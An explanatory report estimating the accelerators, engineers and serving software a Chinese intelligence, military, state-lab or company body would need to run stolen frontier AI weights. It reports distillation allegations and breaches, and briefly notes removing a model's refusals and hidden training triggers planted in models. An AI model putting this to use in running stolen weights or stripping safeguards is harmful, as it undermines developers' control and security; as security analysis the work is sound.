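# Computing power and machine-learning engineers as limits on which state body could run stolen frontier AI weights

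## What a state must do to use stolen weights, and who in China could do it

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that are set by training. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable software and machines can run the model without the developer's consent or oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other American companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of the day, therefore keep the weights of their best models private and sell only access. Many American officials and researchers worry that a foreign intelligence service will steal the weights, and they most often have China's in mind.

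A service that stole a model's weights would hold a very large set of files. To use them, someone would have to load them onto enough specialised chips, supply the software that turns them into a working system, and keep that system running. In China, the operator could be the intelligence service itself, a military unit, a military university, a state laboratory or a company with its own cloud. The choice matters to the thief because whoever runs the model normally has custody of the weights, meaning physical and administrative control over the machines that store them. A service with too few chips or engineers may have to hand the weights to a body that has more, and their secrecy would then depend on that body's staff and networks.

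### What running a model involves

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of words. Software converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, the machine multiplies them by large tables of weights. The final layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand passes. Engineers call this inference, or serving when the output goes to users or other programs.

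Every pass uses the weights, so they must be held in memory that the processor can read very fast. Accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, have such memory, but a frontier model's weights are too large for the memory of a single one. Engineers therefore split them across the accelerators of a node, a single server that usually holds eight, and sometimes across several nodes connected by a fast network.

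Many of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models. In most layers of such a model, the weights are divided into many separate blocks, called experts. A small routing network scores the experts for each token, and the model uses only the few with the highest scores. The weights that any one token uses, called the active parameters, may be a twentieth of the total or less. This greatly reduces the arithmetic per token but does little to reduce the memory needed, since the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be readily available.

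A thief needs a lot of hardware to answer even one question, because the whole model must fit in memory. For the largest published models, that takes one node or a few. After that, a single loaded copy can serve many users at once, and the operator adds machines only as traffic grows. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, reduces the memory needed but also lowers quality somewhat.

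Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights are public and can be downloaded and customised, according to the House Select Committee on China in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models this way, 80,000 Hours noted in *China's AI runs on American chips*. The best known are DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi.

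### Four levels of use

How many chips and people a thief needs depends on what it wants the model for, and the possible uses fall into four levels.

In a trial, a dozen specialists in a closed room run one copy of the model on one or two racks to test what it can do, such as whether it finds flaws in a certain make of router, or how it behaves once they have removed its refusals. Slow answers are acceptable, and an overnight breakdown affects nobody outside the group.

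Unit service supplies one organisation's staff and the agents they run, which are programs that call the model repeatedly to carry out a task with software tools. The organisation might be a cyber unit of a few hundred people whose agents probe foreign networks at all hours. Headcount is a poor guide to demand at this level, because one operator can start many agents. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed, a Chinese attacker linked about twenty AI models, each with its own purpose, and used them against real victims. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a civilian example of an organisation running a model on its own machines. After intruders entered its systems, the company, which hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM 5.2 for its forensic analysis so that neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in it left its infrastructure. An intelligence service would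 have an even stronger reason to avoid other people's servers.

Mass service means running the model for a whole military or economy. A civilian example is ByteDance's chatbot, which 80,000 Hours says has about 380 million monthly users. A military version would give an assistant to every staff officer and clerk in an army of about two million. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money from mass service. He argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI's prices, except perhaps if the model had not been on sale before. China is much better placed than Russia, but 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A stolen model in mass service would therefore compete with existing Chinese services for scarce chips, and it would also be hard to keep secret.

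Further training means building the next model from the stolen one. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, lawfully built its flagship model on an open base model from Moonshot, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A Chinese laboratory could do the same with stolen weights, or use the stolen model to write training material for a smaller and cheaper one. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that a model designed to automate AI research would be especially useful to a thief in this position. This work can occupy a large cluster for weeks or months, and it requires people who have trained large models before.

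Smaller changes to a model cost far less. In a joint investigation of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee estimated the compute cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars. A body that can manage only a trial may therefore still be able to remove a stolen model's refusals. A thief also doesn't have to advance from one level to the next, and for espionage it may never want more than unit service.

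### The candidates

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, oversees the country's intelligence and secret police apparatus and reports to the Communist Party's top political-legal body (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Provincial departments do much of its work, and it has often relied on private contractors for hacking, so it may have access to more machines and staff than its own.

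The Cyberspace Force carries out cyber operations for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It was created in 2024, when the leadership dissolved the Strategic Support Force, and it reports to the Central Military Commission, the Party body under Xi Jinping that commands the military. The research institutes that support its operational units date back to the PLA's former signals-intelligence department and have long experience with large-scale computing.

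Military universities draw on the defence budget and train the officers who would staff a unit running stolen weights. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which is directly under the Central Military Commission, built the Tianhe supercomputers. The Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou teaches cyber operations and signals intelligence. Both have students, researchers, computing equipment and military discipline, a combination few other candidates have.

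State laboratories are civilian. Provincial and city governments set up Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen in the late 2010s to do research at a scale that single universities could not afford, and they provide much of the labs' money. Both labs own large computing installations, but their researchers publish and work with companies, and they did not join an intelligence service.

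The companies have most of the commercial experience. 80,000 Hours divides them into technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger firms such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The giants and Huawei sell computing power from their own data centres, and Huawei also designs the Ascend chips. A firm can make good models without owning the machines. Research obtained by CNN and relayed by World Journal in *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI* points to close ties between Zhipu and the cloud operator Capital Online, whose chips come mostly from Nvidia. CNN could not establish which chips Zhipu uses or whether it obtained them legally.

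No ministry commands these companies the way the Central Military Commission commands a regiment, but the state has other forms of leverage over them. According to the House committees, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Beijing also has a policy of moving technology between the civilian economy and the armed forces, called military-civil fusion. Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, has pointed to that policy as the route by which capabilities taken from American models could reach Chinese military and intelligence systems. Weights could also move the other way, from a spy service to a firm.

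### Theft so far, and the motive for it

By December 2026 no government or company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. Reuters journalist Alexandra Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of weight theft by malicious actors of any kind are known. She was reporting that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt. Months earlier, Senator Banks's office (2026) had published letters asking nine companies whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models.

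American agencies do allege distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities but none of its weights. The company also trains the new model on its own machines, so nobody has to decide who should receive it.

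The nearest recent case involved criminals. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Jonathan Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions at Fireworks, an American company that runs models for other businesses, in which thieves took datasets and other AI-related material. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the thieves reached unfinished AI models. Fireworks attributed the first intrusion to a group that was after money.

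The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a careful intruder may leave no trace and a victim may not disclose the theft. When a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023, the company told its staff and board but not the public, as ITPro recounted in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). That hacker seemed to be a private individual and apparently reached no algorithms or training data. The companies' defences also appear to be weak. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of December 2026 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on the RAND Corporation's five-level security scale. Level 3 means protection against criminal syndicates and insiders, while defending against a leading state requires the levels above it. The Financial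 Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report.

The fullest public account of China's motive is *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Andrew Lohn's testimony of 30 April 2026 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, said that until recently China had only limited reasons to steal AI. That was changing, he said, because the best models had begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in cyber operations. Anthropic had not put Mythos, its model with striking skill at finding software flaws, on general sale, so China would have to steal it to find out what the model could do. AI companies had also accumulated thousands of undisclosed vulnerabilities, which makes them worth breaking into even for a thief who doesn't take the weights.

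These reasons require only the lower of the four levels. A trial would be enough to satisfy curiosity about Mythos, and unit service to gain an edge in hacking. Lohn also named larger aims, strengthening China's own AI industry and weakening American companies' markets and influence. Those would require mass service or further training.

He still called the incentives mixed. Chinese companies compete for wide adoption with cheap, good-enough models, and care less than their American rivals about being first. Beijing blocks American AI services and fears dependence on foreign technology. It also has reason to suspect that a stolen model could contain hidden triggers, since researchers have planted them in models using as few as 250 training documents. An intelligence service that took this danger seriously might keep a stolen model on an isolated machine for a long time before letting a whole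 army use it.

One of Lohn's reasons has since weakened. The House committees cite a September finding by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyber exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, wrote that same month that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not say that either model had been used against China or discuss China's own offensive operations, so his article is evidence only that he follows these models closely.

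Both Lohn and 80,000 Hours estimate that Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones. If that is right, stolen weights would give an advantage for only about that long, and a service that spent four months buying accelerators would lose most of it. This is a reason to give the weights to an organization whose machines are already running, but doing so makes the theft harder to keep secret. Whether speed or secrecy matters more probably depends on how heavily the thief plans to use the model.

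### Open-weight models as the test case

No stolen frontier model is publicly known, so the best available test is what these bodies do with open-weight models. A military unit can download DeepSeek or GLM freely and legally, but it then faces most of the work that a thief would face, since it needs accelerators, serving software and engineers. If the unit runs the model badly, or asks a company to run it, it is probably short of one of those three things. These models are close enough to the frontier for the comparison to be useful. The House committees report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology rated Zhipu's latest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

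The PLA has shown interest in such models since at least October 2024, according to procurement notices that the committees collected and IANS summarised in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). These notices prove only what the buyers wanted.

The comparison makes running stolen weights look easier than it is. Open-weight models usually come with documentation and ready-made serving code, chip makers tune their software for the popular ones, and the developer's engineers are available to help. Stolen weights may come with none of this. A unit that cannot run DeepSeek is unlikely to manage a stolen American model, and even one that runs DeepSeek well might fail.

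The comparison may mislead in two other ways. An army gives away no secrets by letting a contractor install an open model, so its habit of outsourcing that work is weak evidence about whether it would let the same contractor handle a state secret. A leadership that had just acquired the best model in the world could also assign it chips and engineers that no office chatbot would get, and then the records of everyday use would understate what a unit could do.

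## How many accelerators it takes to hold and serve a frontier model

A thief needs enough accelerators to hold the whole model, and more as demand grows. The minimum depends on how much memory each chip has, and the number needed to meet demand depends mostly on how fast the chips can read that memory. Anyone who knows a model's size can estimate both with simple arithmetic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so the examples below use large open-weight ones.

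### Memory

A running model takes up memory in three ways:

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + (conversations × tokens per conversation × cache bytes per token) + overhead

Parameters are the model's weights. The second term is the conversation cache, which engineers call the KV cache. For every token in a text, each layer computes a set of numbers that it uses again when processing later tokens. Recomputing them for the whole text at every step would be very slow, so the machine stores them. Each conversation has its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer. Overhead covers the serving software and its working space.

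Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French AI company Mistral released on 29 October 2026, is a good example. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has roughly a trillion parameters and 128 experts, of which four, plus one that all tokens share, are active at each step. The calculations below use a total of 1.05 trillion parameters. Gerke's *Large 4* gives 49 billion active parameters and the model card gives about 52 billion, a difference too small to matter here.

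At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights take up 2.1 TB. At 8 bits they take up 1.05 TB, and at 4 bits about 0.53 TB. A node of eight Nvidia H200s, with 141 GB each, has 1,128 GB of memory. The 16-bit version needs two nodes, which leaves only 156 GB free. The 8-bit version fits on one node with 78 GB to spare.

That 78 GB has to hold every conversation and all the overhead. ApX, a website that estimates hardware needs, puts the cache of Mistral's previous large model at 69 KB per token. If Large 4's is similar, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 6.9 GB, and the node has room for eleven. One conversation at the model's full length of a million tokens would take 69 GB, almost all the free space. ApX also counts only 90% of an accelerator's memory as usable, which leaves 1,015 GB on eight H200s, slightly too little for the 8-bit weights.

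Sixteen H100s, the older and more common chip, have 80 GB each, or 1,280 GB in total. They can hold the same 8-bit copy with 230 GB free, enough for 33 long conversations. But they fill two servers, so the chips must exchange data over the network between the two, which is much slower than the links inside each one.

### Quantization

Storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 is called quantization. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. To limit the loss of precision, the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block, so that the available values cover the range that block needs. The weights still end up slightly wrong, but the model's answers usually change little because the errors are small and partly cancel out.

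Storing Large 4 at 4 bits leaves about 600 GB free on eight H200s, enough for 87 conversations of 100,000 tokens each instead of 11. The 4-bit copy also fits on a single node of H100s.

How much quality a model loses when compressed depends on the task. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a deployment guide from the makers of a widely used serving program, recommends a 4-bit version of that model because it performs about as well as the 8-bit one. But the developers saw quality drop for contexts longer than 64,000 tokens, and they advise using 8 bits there. Agents often work with contexts longer than that, so a thief who compressed a stolen model to 4 bits might lose the most quality on the agent tasks they wanted it for.

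Developers can avoid much of the quality loss from low precision by preparing a model for it before release. DeepSeek published V4 Pro with the experts, which make up most of the weights, stored at 4 bits and the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, at 8 bits. A thief doesn't know which precision it will find on the developer's servers. If it got only 16-bit weights, it could quantize them itself, but it would have to test whether the smaller copy was as good.

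### The largest open-weight models

The table below gives the same calculations for four of the largest open-weight models of late 2026. The last two columns count nodes of eight H200s and leave some room for conversations, except where noted.

| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Nodes at 8 bits | Nodes at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 (Zhipu) | 0.74 trillion | 1.5 TB | 0.74 TB | 0.37 TB | 1 | 1 |
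| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 2.1 TB | 1.05 TB | 0.53 TB | 1, barely | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 3 | 2 |

The bottom row is probably the best guide to a stolen American model. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 and uses it as a stand-in for them. It gives no basis for the comparison, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. The report also found that K3 doesn't fit on one server of eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H200, so an operator has to split it across servers.

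Two or three nodes are enough to load one copy of even a model this large, so a thief with 24 accelerators and the right software could run it.

### Why reading speed limits output

To produce one token, the machine must read every active weight from memory once and multiply it by the numbers for that token. On modern accelerators the multiplication is quick and the reading is slow. For a single conversation, the speed therefore has a ceiling:

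tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

An H200 can read about 4.8 TB from its memory each second, a rate called its memory bandwidth. At 8 bits, Large 4's 49 billion active parameters take up 49 GB and must be read for each token, so at one H200's bandwidth the ceiling is 98 tokens a second. Eight chips that shared the reading perfectly would reach 784. If all 1.05 trillion weights were active, the ceiling for eight chips would be 37, which explains why mixture-of-experts models are so popular.

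With a single user, real machines stay far below the ceiling because the chips have to exchange results after every layer, and most of them wait while they do. Batching raises total output by processing many conversations at once, so that one reading of a weight serves every token that needs it. *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025) reports a vendor's test of DeepSeek V3.1 on eight H20s, a cut-down chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The node generated 38 tokens a second with one request and 865 with 64 simultaneous requests, though each user then received only about 14. The prompts were only 128 tokens long, which made the work easier than most real use.

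Batching helps a mixture-of-experts model less than it would help an ordinary one, because different tokens need different experts. If each token uses 4 of 128 experts and the choices are spread evenly, a batch of B tokens calls on this share of the experts in a layer:

1 − (1 − 4/128)^B

One token needs 3 percent of the experts, 32 tokens need 64 percent, and 128 tokens need 98 percent. With 128 tokens, the machine reads nearly all the weights at every step, yet each expert works on only about four tokens. Giving each expert enough work takes far larger batches, which need more memory for caches. The German AI company Aleph Alpha concludes in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) that a provider needs several nodes to serve such models effectively. Each accelerator then holds some of the experts and receives all the tokens that need them. A large service therefore gets much more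 output from each chip than a small one. This is part of the economy of scale behind Banerjee's doubt that a thief could undercut OpenAI.

The caches take reading time too. With large batches, the time per step is roughly:

step time = (weights read + conversations × cache per conversation) ÷ total memory bandwidth

If eight H200s hold a 4-bit copy of Large 4 and serve 80 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, they must read 525 GB of weights and 552 GB of cache at every step. At their combined 38.4 TB a second, a step takes 28 milliseconds, so each user gets at most 36 tokens a second and the node generates about 2,850 in total. Without the long conversations, the step would take half as long. This estimate assumes that the model reads its whole cache at every step, which some newer models avoid.

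This is still an upper limit, since it leaves out the time spent on arithmetic, traffic between chips and reading new prompts. Lambda, an American cloud company, served V4 Pro on one node of eight B200s to 32 parallel requests, each with about 8,000 tokens of input. Each request received 28.5 tokens a second, roughly a third of what the memory bandwidth alone would allow. The limit for 4-bit weights is also too high on older chips such as the H100, where, according to vLLM's guide, they save memory but run no faster than 8-bit ones.

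The tokens of a prompt, unlike those of a response, are all known from the start, so the machine can process thousands of them in one pass. Arithmetic speed is then the limit. Large operators therefore often use one group of nodes to read prompts and another to write responses.

### DeepSeek's service in early 2025

DeepSeek has given the fullest public account of a whole service in operation, with figures for 24 hours at the end of February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them. DeepSeek was running V3 and R1, which have 671 billion parameters each, on nodes of eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It used an average of 1,814 accelerators (about 227 nodes) and a peak of 2,224 (278 nodes). At a rental price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the day would have cost $87,072.

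Over those 24 hours the service took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. It reused a cache saved on disk for 56 percent of the input, mostly because follow-up questions are sent with the earlier conversation. Each user received about 20 to 22 tokens a second.

DeepSeek's *open infra index*, a summary in the company's code repository, gives the rates as 73,700 input and 14,800 output tokens per second per node. At those rates, the day's input would keep 95.5 nodes busy around the clock, and its output would occupy another 131.4. The total, 227, matches the average number of nodes DeepSeek reported, so the two rates must belong to separate groups of nodes.

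Others soon came close to these numbers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, an open-source serving program, ran a DeepSeek model on 96 rented H100s. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, the system processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second per node. DeepSeek's own output was lower, partly because its conversations were longer, averaging about 5,000 tokens. A fair estimate is that a well-run node of that generation could generate 15,000 to 20,000 output tokens per second for chat users who accept modest speeds.

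### Measurements from 2026

Agents have since changed the workload. SemiAnalysis recorded real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and replays them on different machines. In its *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. In one sample request, the machine writes 390 tokens, about a paragraph. To do so, it must keep 235,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, in its cache and read 1,600 new ones.

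Most of an agent node's memory therefore goes to caches, and a difference in memory makes a proportionally larger difference in cache capacity. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares eight B300s with eight B200s, which have a third less memory. The weights take the same space on both, so the B300s could keep 43 million tokens of conversation in fast memory and the B200s only 22 million. The B300 node, running 384 agent sessions, had 91 percent of what it needed in fast memory. The B200 node, running 196 sessions, had 73 percent there and fetched most of the rest from the server's slower ordinary memory. H200s could run the model for a few users but became unreasonably slow as the number grew.

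The number of accelerators needed depends as much on the speed each user gets as on the chip. For chat requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 2,178 tokens per second per accelerator when each user gets 30 a second, and 208 when each gets 200. These totals include input, so only about one token in nine is new text. For the agent workload, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports a much higher 71,955 tokens per second per accelerator when each user gets 50 a second, but nearly all of them are old input read from the cache. New text probably accounts for a few hundred tokens a second.

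Older chips can be much slower when a model takes up most of their memory. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second per accelerator when each user gets 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 at the same speed per user, a thirteenth as much. R1's 8-bit weights fit on one node of H200s but need two nodes of H100s. The two tests used different software, so the chips may not account for the whole gap.

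Less public information is available about Huawei's chips. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report that DeepSeek has served part of its own V4 traffic on Huawei hardware since the day of release. They also analyse a run of the smaller V4 Flash on sixteen of Huawei's Ascend 950DT processors, but they held back their speed measurements for a later article. Huawei publishes its own figures, but these give the time per step, not per token. Since V4 can guess several tokens ahead and keep the correct ones, a step may yield more than one token, and the buyer must estimate how many. The evidence shows that Huawei machines can serve a model of this kind commercially, but not how many of them replace one Nvidia node.

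### Nodes for a trial, a unit and a mass service

The table below gives counts of eight-accelerator nodes. The counts start from the measurements for V4 Pro, except for the low figure for mass service, which is based on DeepSeek's 2025 service, and the training figures, which are based on Mistral's runs. The last column assumes that a model three times larger needs three times as many nodes for the same work, and its figures are rounded.

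| Level of use | Assumed demand | Nodes | Nodes, model three times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | A dozen specialists, up to 32 requests at once | 1 to 2 | 3 to 6 |
| Unit service | 1,000 agents working at once | 3 to 90 | 9 to 270 |
| Mass service | 10 million chat users a day | 135 to 600 | 400 to 1,800 |
| Further training | One large run | 375 to 475 | More nodes or more time |

For a trial, memory is the only real constraint. Lambda's single node of B200s served 32 requests at once, more than a group of twelve would normally send. A team running V4 Pro at 8 bits on H200s would need two nodes. If it accepted slow answers, even one node of H20s would be enough for a model the size of DeepSeek V3.1. SemiAnalysis puts the retail rental price of a B200 at $2.60 an hour, so renting a node costs about $500 a day. A thief would want its own machines to keep custody of the weights, but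 the rental price shows that the cost would be small for a state.

The number of accelerators needed for unit service has the widest range, because the newest chips are so much better at running agents. The best comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware. Its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test in which simulated agents work through recorded programming tasks while the testers add more agents until answers become too slow. NVIDIA reports the results for V4 Pro at the lowest speed tier. Its GB300 rack, which links 72 accelerators so closely that they work almost as one machine, served 57.5 agents per accelerator, compared with 1.4 for the H200.

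A thousand agents would therefore need about 18 of the accelerators in a GB300 rack, or 714 H200s in 90 nodes. SemiAnalysis' B300 test gives a result close to the lower figure. At 384 sessions per node, a thousand sessions would need three nodes. That count is optimistic because some of those sessions are always waiting for a tool or a person.

The H200 figure is probably too pessimistic. Nvidia tuned the GB300 set-up, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 one and warns that a specialist might get better performance from it. Nvidia also gives the test's lowest tier as 30 tokens a second per agent, whereas Artificial Analysis gives it as 20. Even if careful tuning tripled the H200's result, a unit would still need about 30 nodes.

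A hacking unit might also need much less hardware than the benchmark implies. Quilici and colleagues point out that very long-running agents don't need quick answers, and that a machine can serve more of them if it is allowed to respond slowly. An agent that probes a foreign network all night can wait ten seconds for each step. This works only if the caches still fit in memory, and H200s do worst on that condition.

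The number of accelerators needed for mass service depends on how much people use the model. If ten million people a day each receive 5,000 tokens of output, or about ten answers of moderate length, the service must generate 50 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek's 2025 service generated about 740 million tokens per node per day. At that rate, the operator would need 67 nodes. SemiAnalysis' figure for V4 Pro on B200s, at 30 tokens a second per user, is only 167 million per node per day, because V4 Pro is more than twice as large as R1 and the test reuses none of its long inputs. At that rate, the operator would need 300 nodes. Most people ask questions during working hours, so covering the peak would take perhaps twice the average capacity, or 135 to 600 nodes (roughly 1,100 to 4,800 accelerators).

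By the same reckoning, a chat assistant for all two million members of the PLA would take about 27 to 120 nodes, which a medium-sized data centre could provide. A service like ByteDance's would take 10,000 to 45,000 accelerators if a quarter of its 380 million monthly users came each day. Agents for the PLA would need far more computing power than chat. If one in ten members had an agent working at the same time, the 200,000 agents would require about 3,500 accelerators in GB300 racks or more than 140,000 of the older H200s, a number that would strain even a large cloud company.

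### Larger models, longer contexts and slower chips

Measurements roughly support the assumption that the number of machines must grow in proportion to the model's size. Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, which relays SemiAnalysis' data, gives 4,051 tokens per second per B300 for Kimi K3 and 8,337 for V4 Pro on the agent workload, at 100 tokens a second per user. K3 has 1.75 times as many parameters and about half the throughput. At 150 tokens a second per user, V4 Pro's throughput is more than three times K3's, so a bigger model needs the most extra hardware when users want faster output.

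Long contexts can take as much memory as a larger model. V4 Pro uses a new form of attention that, according to Shan and colleagues, cuts the cache fiftyfold at a million tokens. Nobody outside the American companies knows how well their closed models reduce the cache. If a stolen model needed 69 KB per token, as Mistral's previous model does, a thousand agents with 100,000 tokens each would need about 6.9 TB of cache. That is about the memory of six H200 nodes, not counting the weights.

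Using slower chips makes the least difference for a trial and the most for agents. One reason is that a chip with little memory left after loading the weights must keep fetching caches from elsewhere. Another is that older chips can't do 4-bit arithmetic directly, as the newest ones do. A unit equipped with Huawei accelerators would probably be nearer the H200's end of the range than the GB300's, but that's a guess without a published throughput figure. All these counts also assume well-tuned software. For V4 Pro on B200s, Shan and colleagues measured a throughput gain of about 1.7 times from software improvements alone in the six weeks after release. A unit that couldn't make such improvements would need correspondingly more chips.

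Electricity is a smaller obstacle. Nvidia's figures imply that the accelerators running a thousand agents draw about 0.4 megawatts if they are H200s, and about 16 kilowatts if they are in a GB300 rack. Cooling and the rest of the servers add to both. Even the larger load is modest for a military data centre, though it would be hard to accommodate in an ordinary office building.

### Further training

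An operator can serve a model by running independent copies of it, but training on the same accelerators requires thousands of them to work in step and exchange results constantly. A force with 400 nodes scattered over twenty sites could run a large service, but it couldn't use those nodes efficiently for a single training run.

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell accelerators, Gerke reports. It trained the model's predecessor on 3,000 H200s, according to Nvidia's model page, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. Training costs depend on how long the runs took as well as on cluster size. American frontier developers almost certainly use much larger clusters for their best models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still clearly outperform Large 4 on software tasks.

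A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. A model with 49 billion active parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this class, therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. A Blackwell accelerator can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, and large runs achieve perhaps a third of that, so 3,800 of them would take about a month. A model with three times as many active parameters would take more than three months, or more than eight on the same number of H200s, which are about 40 percent as fast.

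A thief who starts from finished weights can skip most of this training. Training the larger model further on a tenth as many tokens would occupy the 3,800 Blackwell accelerators for about ten days, or the same number of H200s for less than a month. The run would still need all those chips in one place on a fast network, and even a short run at that scale would be hard to hide from the people who manage the data centre.

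## The software that turns weights into a working service

The node counts above assume well-tuned software. The developer of a closed model writes that software for its own machines, and a thief would have it only if the break-in reached the code as well as the weights.

### What a file of weights lacks

The largest gap is the architecture, the operations a model performs and their order. A file of weights usually gives the name and size of each table but leaves out the arithmetic that connects the tables, and developers keep changing that arithmetic. Shan and colleagues explain that in DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, some attention layers keep a window of recent tokens and add one compressed cache entry for every 128 tokens. Other layers compress four tokens into one entry and then select the entries that matter for the next word. DeepSeek described all this in a paper, but someone with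 only the weights would have had to work it out. Outsiders don't know how many such inventions the closed American models contain.

Code that gets a detail wrong may still run. When V4 Pro came out, one routine in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program, treated each token as 4,096 numbers, the size used by the smaller V4 Flash, instead of V4 Pro's 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the program ran without crashing but produced invalid text. Shan and colleagues found the fault and wrote the repair. They and Nvidia had the published design and other programs that ran the model correctly, both of which a thief might lack.

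The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. It is a small piece of software, but the numbering is arbitrary, so running a model with the wrong tokenizer produces nonsense. Chat models also need special markers that show where a user's message ends or where a tool's output begins. These conventions are intricate enough that DeepSeek published a separate component, deepseek-recipe, which converts between common request formats and the token sequences its models use. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption*, deepseek-recipe lets other companies' installations behave exactly like DeepSeek's own.

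A kernel is a short program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a particular kind of chip. General frameworks such as PyTorch, which most AI researchers use, include a version of nearly every basic operation, so a new model will often run without special kernels, but very slowly. Shan and colleagues measured this on the MI355X, an accelerator from Nvidia's rival AMD. On the day of V4 Pro's release, each user got one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers then replaced the general routines with kernels written for the chip and got the model's 4-bit format working. After 26 days, throughput on the same hardware was more than 100 times higher.

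The scheduler decides which requests the machine processes together at each step. Early serving software kept a batch together until its longest answer finished, which left much of the machine idle. Current software adds a new request to the batch as soon as another finishes. It also divides the conversation cache into small pages, so that a short conversation doesn't reserve as much space as a long one. Without a good scheduler, an operator loses most of the gains from batching.

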